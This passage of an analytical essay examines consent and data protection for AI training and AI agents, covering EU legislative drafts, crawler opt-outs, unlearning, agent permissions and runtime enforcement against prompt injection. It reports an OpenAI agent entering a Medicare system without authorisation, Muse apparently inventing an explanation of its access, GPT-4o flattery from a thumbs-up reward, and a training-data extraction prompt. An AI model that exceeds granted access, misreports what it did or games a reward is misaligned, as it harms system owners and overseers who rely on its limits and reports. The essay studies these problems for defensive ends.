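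Another part of the package, Article 88b, would have made consent machine-readable. People would have set their choice once in the browser, which would have sent it to every website. KIberblick reports that websites would have had to respect the signal and that large browser makers would have had four years to provide it. A program could have tested whether a website complied by sending a refusal and watching for tracking, much as Santos and colleagues tested banners. The signal would have standardised how people express a choice, but left open whether one general setting counts as specific and informed consent.

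The member states changed their minds about AI training during 2026. By March they had removed the new definition of personal data from their draft. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the member states explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Businesses objected, and in September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) called for the article's return, saying that a mention of legitimate interest in a recital would leave too much uncertainty and invite different interpretations. The letter also welcomed the deletion of the browser signal.

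The Irish presidency of the Council then restored the idea as Article 88bis, and the member states approved it on 21 October 2026. Under their text, a company may develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties, as KIberblick explains.

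The Council dropped the browser signal. Germany and France had opposed it, warning that it would harm the European economy, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The Council replaced it with longer lists of cookies that need no consent and, KIberblick reports, a rule that refusing must take one click. A program can easily test that rule, but people would still have to refuse on every website separately.

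Commentators disagree about what Article 88bis would change. The privacy organisation noyb, which brings complaints and lawsuits against technology companies, argues in its *AI* (2026) that AI processing would automatically count as lawful and that companies' profits would typically prevail over people's rights. It thinks the safeguards add nothing, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already apply. According to KIberblick, the balancing test would stay because it is part of legitimate interest, and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

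KIberblick's reading fits the article's reference to legitimate interest better, and under it the right to object would extend further than it does today. But noyb is right that there is a risk authorities and courts will take the article to mean that developers normally win the balancing test. Alice would then have to show why her case was an exception, and the outcome would depend mainly on whether the company used the data "in the context of AI", a phrase wide enough to cover almost any modern software.

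Others object for different reasons. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European education unions, urged governments to reject the article because it would let large technology companies train on students' and teachers' data. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked having a special rule for one technology in an otherwise technology-neutral law, and that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole package, but Germany was not defending consent. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), its government had asked for tighter limits on people's rights to information and correction.

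The European Parliament has yet to take a position, and the two members in charge disagree. Ströbele Romero reports that the social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. In late November, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported on a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and from one industry, but the respondents opposed a change that might benefit their employers.

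### Opt-out signals for crawlers

Scrapers can't read Alice's mind, but they can read a file. The oldest signal of this kind is robots.txt, a text file in which a website tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, where they may go. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site:

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

A website's owner can check compliance with robots.txt in the server log, which shows whether a crawler that identifies itself as GPTBot requested a page after reading the file. But robots.txt has three gaps as a substitute for consent. The website's owner writes the file, so the shop decides for Alice. The file covers which crawlers may visit, not what their operators do with the pages, so a company that crawls for a search engine could later train on the same copies. And a new file doesn't affect copies made earlier.

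The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in 2025 to deal with the second gap. Its drafts define a vocabulary that lets a website express its preference about AI training separately from its preference about search. A preference can be yes, no or absent, so a crawler needn't treat a missing statement as permission. The signal still expresses the website's preference, not that of each person mentioned on the site, and the format doesn't force anyone to comply.

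EU copyright law gives one type of signal legal force. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use, for example by machine-readable means for online content. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. The opt-out belongs to the copyright holder. If a photographer takes Alice's portrait, he can reserve his rights, while she can only object under data protection law. If he allows mining, a developer cannot infer from this whether she agrees.

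Under the data protection rules, according to the EDPB, a developer should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt or similar measures, but a missing file "does not amount to consent". A specification can therefore include the requirement "signal present → do not scrape", but it can't treat the absence of a signal as consent.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly such signals spread across 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within about a year, new restrictions in robots.txt had closed off roughly 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The paper also found that many websites' terms of service did not match their robots.txt files, so a crawler that obeys the file may still violate the terms.

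Crawlers don't comply with robots.txt consistently. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and observed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file at all. Bots that hide their identity are harder to assess, so the real rate of compliance may be lower. A study like this also can't show what happened to the pages afterwards, and an operator whose crawler complies fully might still buy the same pages from someone else.

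### The settings in chatbots

Chatbot companies can ask their users directly for consent, and most do so with a switch. The table shows how three services handled personal accounts in autumn 2025. Business accounts had separate terms.

| Service | If the user did nothing | After switching training off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | New chats could go into training | New chats stayed out |
| Claude (Anthropic) | A notice asked users to decide, with the switch set to "on" | New chats stayed out, and the company kept them for 30 days instead of up to five years |
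| Gemini (Google) | Adults' chats could go into training | New chats stayed out, but Google still kept them for up to 72 hours |

If these companies relied on consent, a switch that is on by default would not give valid consent, for the same reason that Planet49's pre-ticked cookie box did not. Under legitimate interest, the same switch works as an unconditional opt-out, which the board recommends. An auditor who records the default setting therefore needs to know the legal basis before reporting a violation.

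The switch also covers only the person who sets it. If Alice's sister pastes Alice's medical letter into a chatbot to have it explained, the sister's setting determines whether the letter may be used for training. The member states considered a stricter rule for such cases. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft under which the exception for sensitive data would not have covered anything collected through prompts.

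### Why the log stops at the training run

Until training begins, the tools for enforcing consent work much as before. The shop can log each review, check for an objection and keep the review out of the training set. An enforcer can observe the event trains(m, d, Alice) and block it. Enforcement is different after training begins because of how training works.

In a simplified form, each training step changes the model's parameters θ a little so that the model predicts an item d better:

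θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old, d)

L measures the model's error on item d, ∇L is the direction in which this error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training on Alice's review changes perhaps billions of the model's numbers by tiny amounts. Each later step starts from numbers already changed by her review, so its result depends partly on the review too. At the end, no part of the model stores the review by itself, and subtracting one step can't undo its effect.

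When someone later asks the model for a recipe, the program uses the parameters, all of which her review may have affected slightly. It never retrieves the review, so the log can't contain an entry like uses(m, review, Alice, recipes). Neither of the two remaining rules is useful. One would count every answer as a use of every training item, so a single withdrawal would block the entire model. The other would count no answer as a use, and the enforcer would report perfect compliance because the withdrawal rule would never apply.

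In the enforcer by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, tags pass from user input to everything computed from it. This is a problem for AI training, because a model trained on the reviews of a million customers would carry a million tags, and so would every sentence it produced.

Output that contains Alice's data is one kind of later event that is still visible. A filter can compare each answer with a list of protected text and block matches. This works well for her telephone number but poorly for a paraphrase of what she wrote. The developer also has to store her data in the list in order to block them.

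The law partly avoids the problem by making the rules for a trained model depend on whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the training data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully, though authorities can still punish the unlawful training. If the model isn't anonymous, the unlawful training counts against a developer that later relies on legitimate interest.

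Extraction tests can refute a claim of anonymity but can't easily prove it, because a model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began to output passages from its training data, some of which contained personal details. The researchers spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 training examples from a model that had seemed to reveal very little in ordinary use. OpenAI has long since blocked this prompt.

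### What removal can guarantee

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the item from the dataset | Future training on this dataset will not include that copy | The existing model and other copies |
| Retrain the model without the item | The new model owes nothing to that copy | The same facts in other documents, and any old models still in use |
| Unlearn it by adjusting the finished model | Nothing in general for large language models | Possible traces that someone could recover |
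| Filter the output | The filter blocks what it recognises | The data in the model |

Only retraining removes an item's influence completely, but retraining a large model for each request would be far too expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the data among several separate models and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only the model that used the item, starting from the point where the item was added. This still removes the item's influence completely, but the developer has to plan for it from the start, and splitting the data can make the combined model less accurate.

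Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the item. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models that had to stay useful for other tasks retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the parameters with fewer digits, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, raised the share to 83%, because the adjustments were so small that rounding removed many of them. An inspector who tested only the model before rounding would have greatly overestimated how much had been deleted. Methods have improved since, but in July 2026 the EDPB still wrote that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and treated guaranteed unlearning as a future possibility.

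A developer may also find it hard to prove that its model has unlearned something. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with and without a particular item can produce practically the same parameters. An auditor therefore can't establish from the finished model whether the item was used to train it. The auditor has to check the procedure, for example by observing the retraining or examining a record of it that the developer can't falsify.

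The EDPB says authorities may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. Deleting a model is easy to verify on the developer's own servers, but much harder once the developer has published the parameters and thousands of people have downloaded them.

Privacy World's legal blog analysis *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but says the board's requirements don't always account for these limits. This criticism is fair for requirements that assume data can be deleted from a model, but applies less to those that take effect before training, when the data can still be deleted.

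The waiting period is the best example, because it turns an objection into something a program can enforce. A developer could adopt this rule, with 90 days as its own choice, since the board asks only for a "reasonable" period:

trains(m, d, u) IMPLIES ( ONCE[at least 90 days ago] notice(d) ) AND NOT ( ONCE objects(u) )

In words, the developer may train on an item only if it published a notice about the item at least 90 days earlier and the person has not objected. For the shop's own customers, u is the account that wrote the review. For scraped text, the developer has to work out whom the text describes. If a forum post mentions "Alice from the bakery", a filter that searches for her full name will miss it. To find the post, the developer would need more information about her, and collecting it would create another privacy risk.

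## Does the method carry over to AI agents that handle personal data?

Suppose Alice gives an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools and accounts, access to her mail and calendar. She writes: "Book me an appointment with a dermatologist next week." The agent has to find a clinic, compare its free times with hers and send it some information about her. On the way, it could read, send and keep much more than the task needs:

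| | Covered by her instruction | Doubtful | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | When she is free next week | What her other appointments are, and old mail from clinics | Her sister's letter about an illness |
| Send | Her name, telephone number and preferred times, to the clinic | Her insurance number and the reason for her visit, to the clinic | The reason for her absence, to her manager |
| Keep | The new calendar entry | The clinic's name, for next time | A note in the agent's memory that she has a skin problem |

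Alice's instruction specifies a result but doesn't mention any data. One could assume that it covers any data the agent needs for the task. This settles the first column but not the second. If Alice has a free afternoon, the agent only needs to know when she is busy. If her week is full, it also needs to know which appointments she could move. It might even have to ask her manager to postpone a meeting, though it could do that without mentioning her dermatologist appointment.

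Under the GDPR, the company that runs the agent can rely on its contract with Alice to use much of the ordinary data. It will usually need her explicit consent to use health data, because contract is not among the exceptions that allow their use. The appointment probably counts as health data. In its *Lindenapotheke* judgment (2024), the CJEU interpreted the term broadly to include customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, even those that need no prescription.

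### What people connect, and what the agents ask

Meta released its agent Muse in the United States in September 2026. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's e-mail, calendar or health information. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, users choose whether Muse may only read their e-mail or also send it, and Muse checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an e-mail or buying something.

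OpenAI's agents, called dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the European Economic Area, on 2 December 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The GDPR therefore protects some of their users. A dot starts with what ChatGPT has already stored in memory about the user (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*), so it may have information about Alice's skin problem before she connects her mail. It can also log in to websites with her saved passwords. She approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026).

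For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, though not every user sees all of them. Applied to Alice's task, they work roughly like this:

| Setting | Reading her mail | Writing to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow read actions | No question | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | No question if it rates the action as low-risk | May ask or refuse, because sending mail can count as higher-risk |
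| Allow all actions | No question | No question |

These settings apply to a whole app or account, so none of them lets Alice open only the mail from her clinics and keep her sister's letter closed.

The mail provider sets a second limit through *access scopes*, the named permissions a person grants to an outside program. Google's calendar has a scope that reveals only when someone is free or busy, which fits Alice's task almost exactly. Gmail's scope for reading mail covers every message in the account. A narrower scope reveals only details such as the sender and subject, so the agent could not use it to find an insurance number.

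The settings also make permission more complicated to withdraw than to give. Where ChatGPT offers "Always allow", one click permits future actions without further questions. If Alice later switches back to "Always ask", the app stays connected, and according to OpenAI she has to disconnect the account to stop future access. Memory, data retention and model training have separate controls. If the company relies on her consent, an inspector could check whether withdrawing it is as easy as giving it by counting the steps for each, as with cookie banners.

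### What the Model Context Protocol asks for

Many agents access external accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under the consent principles in the 2025 versions of its specification, users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. An application must have a user's explicit consent before it passes that user's data to a server or uses a tool.

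The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce these principles. The protocol defines the messages that programs exchange, but an application can send a correctly formed request for Alice's mail without asking her. The specification therefore tells developers to build their own procedures for consent and access control.

Part of this is easy to check. In the notation used for logs, with u for the user, a for the agent and k for a tool:

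calls(a, k, u) IMPLIES ONCE consents(u, a, k)

An enforcer outside the agent could block any call that breaks this rule. But a click on "Always allow" in January satisfies the rule for every call until December, whatever the agent later reads or sends. The formula also omits the condition that users understand what they permit.

The description may also be wrong. For example, a server can label its own tool as read-only even if it isn't. Under the specification, applications are not to trust such labels unless they trust the server. Testing only the supplier's label would therefore not verify what the tool does.

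### Whether people read the prompts

Smartphone users have faced permission requests for much longer than users of AI agents have. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation. Today's prompts are shorter and appear closer to the action they authorize, so people may read them more often. But more recently, nearly all the parents who tried to understand a privacy policy and failed the quiz agreed to the policy anyway.

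A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Some figures from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, help to separate the two explanations. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a closed area of the computer, and needs permission for anything beyond it. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a mode in which a second AI agent, not the user, decides on these requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside the company with 10,000 actions:

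- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox
- 720 needed a decision, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7
- after 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

A person who clicked "yes" on all 720 requests without reading them would have agreed with the reviewer in 713 cases, or 99%, and approved all seven requests that it denied. A careful person might have approved almost as many, so to find out whether users read the prompts, a tester would have to insert requests that they ought to refuse and count how many they approve. The requirement could be "users refuse at least 90% of planted requests that exceed the task", but someone would first have to decide which requests exceed the task.

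Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions at all. A rule that requires an agent to ask before every action is easy to verify, but it may protect people less than a rule that requires fewer questions.

It can also be hard to establish afterwards what a user permitted. In September 2026 the journalist Jason Aten complained that Muse had asked him about a private conversation although he hadn't given it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse answered that it had seen only notification previews (Tsai, 2026, *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*). Meta denied that its product had read the messages without his consent. Reece, a software developer, wrote test code for his own Mac and found that the operating system blocked access to the message database unless the user had granted full disk access (Reece, 2026, *Muse privacy and trust*). Reece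 believes that Muse invented its explanation, but he couldn't reconstruct what had happened.

Neither the agent's explanation nor Reece's test on another computer proves what Aten had allowed. An operating system record of when a user grants access and each time a program uses that access would be better evidence. Meta promises users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done. Such a trail can show that Muse opened a message, but it can settle a dispute about permission only if it also records the permission and the agent can't alter it.

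### Which flows of information are appropriate

Even a careful answer to "May the agent send mail?" is too coarse for Alice's case, because the same sentence about her skin belongs in a message to the clinic and not in one to her manager. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* starts from this difference. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and describes each flow by five things:

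| Element | Message to the clinic | Message to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice, through her agent | Alice, through her agent |
| Recipient | The clinic | Her manager |
| Subject | Alice | Alice |
| Type of data | Health | Health |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, for treatment | None that would usually allow it |

Consent is only one possible term of transmission. Others include confidentiality, a legal duty to report, and an exchange in which both sides reveal information. Under the theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, such as medicine or work.

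In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, with Nissenbaum among them, translated the idea into temporal logic. Their central condition looks roughly like this in the notation used here:

ALWAYS ( FORALL s, r, q, m, t. ( sends(s, r, m) AND contains(m, q, t) ) IMPLIES ( some positive norm holds AND every negative norm holds ) )

Here s sends message m to r, and m contains information of type t about person q. A *positive norm* describes a flow that the setting allows, and a *negative norm* adds a condition that a flow must meet. A positive norm for Alice's clinic could be:

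role(s, patient) AND role(r, clinic) AND q = s AND t IN health

Under this norm, patients may send clinics health information about themselves. If no positive norm fits a message, the condition forbids it. Alice's manager isn't a clinic, so the agent may not tell him about her skin unless another norm allows it.

Negative norms can refer to past events. Barth and colleagues give an example from American health privacy law, which lets a patient receive her psychotherapy notes only if a psychiatrist has already approved it. The operator ONCE can express this condition, just as it expresses earlier consent. Barth and colleagues also translated parts of American laws on children's and financial data.

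Someone has to supply the formula's roles, types and norms. Suppose the agent writes to Alice's manager, "Alice has a medical appointment on Thursday." The manager may need to know that she will be absent, but the message also contains health information. A strict program would block it, while many employees would think it harmless. If the manager is also an old friend, the norms of friendship might allow the agent to share all the details of the appointment. The theory makes it easier to find the source of such a disagreement, but doesn't resolve it.

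### How often models share too much

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses contextual integrity to test models. The researchers collected privacy norms from laws, earlier research and crowdsourcing, and turned each into a short story and then into a simulated task for an agent. The agent might read a user's mail and notes and then have to write a message. The researchers checked whether that message revealed the sensitive detail. GPT-4 leaked it in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy.

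The models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether a flow of information was acceptable. An auditor who only questioned a model about privacy would therefore have overestimated how well it protects privacy while carrying out a task.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests how models use information they remember about people. It uses invented users, each with more than 100 personal attributes, and tasks for which some attributes are necessary and others inappropriate. A user's medical condition, for example, might belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a bank. The worst-performing model disclosed up to 69% of attributes where they were inappropriate.

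OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better on a single task, inappropriately revealing 0.1% of attributes. But the share it had inappropriately revealed at least once rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because it revealed different attributes in different runs. A requirement that "the agent reveals at most 1% of protected attributes" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of tasks. Personal agents work for the same person for months, so a low rate per task can still add up.

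Lower leakage rates often came with less useful answers. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told models to be careful about privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing, and an agent that tells a clinic nothing can't book an appointment. A fair test has to measure both oversharing and failure to share what the task requires.

Both studies used older, weaker models than today's, so their rates probably overstate how much current agents leak. Like the accuracy test for Cosmic, these tests depend on an answer key, and people from another country or profession might have made different choices about which attributes belong in which message.

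### Checking each action outside the model

A rule in the model's instructions only influences what the model tends to do. Runtime enforcement gives a firmer guarantee, because a program outside the model checks every *tool call*, the request by which an agent reads a file, sends a message or makes a payment. For the appointment, Alice's policy might be:

sends(agent, r, d) IMPLIES ( r = clinic AND type(d) IN {name, telephone number, free times} )

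This policy blocks any message to her manager, even if the model misunderstood her or read a web page with hidden instructions to forward her mail. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections against such instructions reduce the risk without removing it. But the policy also stops the agent from sharing the reason for her visit. If the clinic needs the reason to choose a doctor, the agent has to stop and ask.

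The program must also recognise types of data in ordinary sentences. "I'm free any day after my chemotherapy" reveals a diagnosis as well as free times. If the program relies on a language model to classify the sentence, its guarantee is only as reliable as that classification. The same limit applied to the facts that Cosmic extracted from web forms.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) reduce this dependence in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their system, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the mail and other untrusted text, for example to extract a clinic's address, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a policy before every tool call. Text in a received e-mail can still supply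 a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as e-mail, banking and travel, with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Someone must write the policies, and when a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, CaMeL prompts the user. Too many prompts would bring back the problem of people approving without reading.

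A reviewing agent reduces usefulness less. In the Codex example, users had to answer three questions instead of 720. Meta and OpenAI use related designs for personal agents. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a separate agent, the Sentinel, approves it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists rules that users can write themselves and a separate check before a dot acts. A second model can detect that a message about chemotherapy contains more than someone's availability. But its approval is a judgement, not a proof that the action follows a stated policy, so the model needs testing like any other judge.

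The two methods can work together. Fixed rules suit limits that Alice can state exactly, such as "send nothing to my employer", and a reviewer could check the messages those rules allow. Even with both, Alice would not know what the clinic will do with her data once it receives them.

### May an agent click "accept"?

The clinic's booking page may itself ask for consent, for example through a cookie banner and a checkbox for a health newsletter. The agent would have to deal with both before it could finish.

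Morel and Fischer-Hübner classify privacy decisions by type and by how automated they are. They distinguish technical permissions and stated preferences from consent and rejection, which have direct legal effect. Each decision can be manual, semi-automated (software suggests and the person decides) or fully automated. They conclude that fully automated rejection can be lawful, but that fully automated consent almost always conflicts with the GDPR because it is neither informed nor freely given and involves no affirmative act by the person.

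Some browser tools already accept cookies on the user's behalf. The extension "I don't care about cookies" removes banners and accepts cookies where necessary. A version of Firefox's banner handling refused when it could and otherwise accepted. Morel and Fischer-Hübner do not consider the acceptance valid consent in either case. Consent-O-Matic, by contrast, leaves the banner on the screen if it can't deal with it, so that the user decides. Morel and Fischer-Hübner also reject a proposal under which software would consent, hold the data back for a while and give the person time to object, because silence during that period would not count as consent.

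The law supports treating a yes differently from a no. Tracking cookies are forbidden without consent, so an agent that refuses them leaves Alice in the same position as if she hadn't answered. Article 21(5) of the GDPR also expressly allows people to object by automated means. But refusal can have consequences she didn't expect. If the clinic sends reminders only to people who accept messages, an agent that refuses everything might cause her to miss her appointment.

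Accurate predictions don't remove the objection to automated consent, because the GDPR requires a person to indicate their wishes, and a program's correct guess doesn't meet that requirement. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 smartphone users and built a program that predicted their permission decisions correctly 96.8% of the time. It made about a quarter as many errors as phones that ask only on first use. A program like this may match Alice's wishes better than her own hurried clicks do, a possibility that Morel and Fischer-Hübner take seriously.

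The best counterargument is that Alice did act when she instructed the agent. Contract law accepts this kind of reasoning. The *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations text that countries can adopt, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure. If the agent books a paid appointment, Alice may well owe the fee.

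Consent to data use must meet stricter conditions than a contract. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines allow for consent through browser settings, but only if the settings separate the purposes and name the controllers. The instruction "Accept whatever you need to book the appointment" does neither. Alice doesn't know which clinic the agent will choose, let alone which advertising companies the clinic's website works with. The browser signal that the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus would have had the same problem.

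An agent could still carry out a decision that Alice has made. Suppose it shows her the clinic's name and the purpose, "reminders by text message", and she answers yes. The agent then ticks the box. The rule for controller c and purpose p would be:

accepts(agent, c, p) IMPLIES ONCE ( agrees(Alice, c, p) AND ONCE shown(Alice, c, p) )

This is Morel and Fischer-Hübner's semi-automated case, and an enforcer could check it if the agent reports the purpose correctly. To account for a change of mind, the rule would also need the SINCE operator from the withdrawal rule. The agent could ask only about choices that affect the task and refuse everything else by default, so Alice would see one question instead of a long banner.

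This rule doesn't help the clinic prove that Alice consented, as *Orange România* requires. The clinic's log shows the same tick and time whether Alice ticked the box, her agent ticked it on her instructions, or her agent ticked it just to reach the next page. As more visitors send agents, a click becomes weaker evidence of what any visitor wants, even on a form that passes every test for banners. The agent could send a signed record of Alice's decision with the click, but the clinic would need a reason to trust that record.

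### People who never gave the agent permission

Alice can make choices about her own data, but her mailbox also contains her sister's letter, a colleague's complaint and a friend's new address, and none of these people has consented. Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner party invitations. Those restrictions may reveal sensitive data, such as a friend's illness or religion.

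The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so Alice may keep a list of her friends' allergies. According to recital 18, however, it still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities. A company that runs an agent in Europe therefore can't rely on Alice's exemption for its own processing, and it can't treat her consent as her friends' consent.

Most controls on agents, like the training switches in chatbots, are available only to the user. Meta lets a user opt out of training or tell Muse to forget something, but her friend can do neither and may not know that the agent exists. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says that a training setting applies to eligible conversations on personal plans, with further limits on some connected sources. Those limits could also protect the friend if they exclude mail the friend wrote.

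Asking everyone for permission would make an agent nearly useless, since it couldn't open a message until the sender had replied. It would also require the agent to contact people who have nothing to do with the task. A more practical specification could restrict what happens to their data. With q for the person whom item d describes:

keeps(agent, d) AND q ≠ user IMPLIES needed(d, current task)

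Under this rule, the agent may read about a friend's allergy while it plans the dinner but must not keep the information afterwards. This is less convenient for Alice, who has to mention the allergy again next time. A company could choose a milder rule that lets the agent keep the note but use it only for future dinners.

A tester can look for violations by planting a fact. She puts an email about an invented friend's illness in a test mailbox, asks the agent to book an appointment, and some weeks later gives it an unrelated task in which the illness might come up. If the agent mentions the illness, it kept the fact. An inspector would also have to check the agent's storage, because the fact may still be there even if the agent doesn't mention it. The program also has to identify everyone an item describes. For example, "my sister's doctor says we should both be tested" is about two people.

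### Access that nobody had authorised

The agent in Alice's case had been given an account to work in, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a system whose owner had given it no access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

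OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

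Several requirements sound as if they should have excluded this, but not all of them would have:

| Requirement | Would it have ruled out the access? |
|---|---|
| Use no personal data without consent | No, on what OpenAI found |
| Use only data relevant to the task | Probably not, because Medicare statistics are relevant to medical spending |
| Stop when a source refuses access | Only if a refusal also covers similar data held elsewhere |
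| Use only what the owner has published or opened to the agent | Yes |

The missing permission here was not a data subject's but that of the organisation that runs the system, and it would have been missing even if the server had held nothing but traffic counts. A specification for agents therefore needs a separate rule, for agent a and resource r:

accesses(a, r) IMPLIES ( published(r) OR ONCE grants(owner(r), a, r) )

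The word "published" is hard to specify. A program might treat everything a server returns as published, but then the rule would have allowed the agent to keep the non-public data it obtained. A stricter proxy is a list of permitted sites and datasets, which an enforcer can check before each request, though the agent would lose some useful sources that nobody thought to list. For work that needs the open web, a developer could allow ordinary reading everywhere and forbid attempts to change files or reach restricted areas, although a program won't always recognise these attempts.

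Writing the rule down wouldn't have been enough, because an agent can ignore a written rule. An enforcer would have had to apply it to internal agents as well as to products, and someone would have had to read the logs sooner. Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, and wrote to the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. The letter came 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

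A deadline for telling the owner would be easy to check. The GDPR sets a deadline for notifying the authority, normally 72 hours after a controller learns of a breach, but it applies only to breaches of personal data. Even in Europe, it wouldn't have covered an incident in which the agent read no one's data.

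## What could AI safety borrow when it specifies acceptable data use?

AI developers train a system towards targets they have written down or turned into rewards, but the system may meet those targets in ways nobody wanted. AI safety researchers call this the specification problem. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's published rules discouraged flattery, but that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were a proxy for good answers, much as an unticked box is a proxy for a free choice. Users presumably gave some flattering answers a thumbs-up.

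A rule can fail because it doesn't express what people want, or because the trained system doesn't follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the second kind of failure. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. An enforcer that blocks an e-mail after someone withdraws consent has only the first problem, because it didn't learn its rule from examples.

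### What developers publish about data

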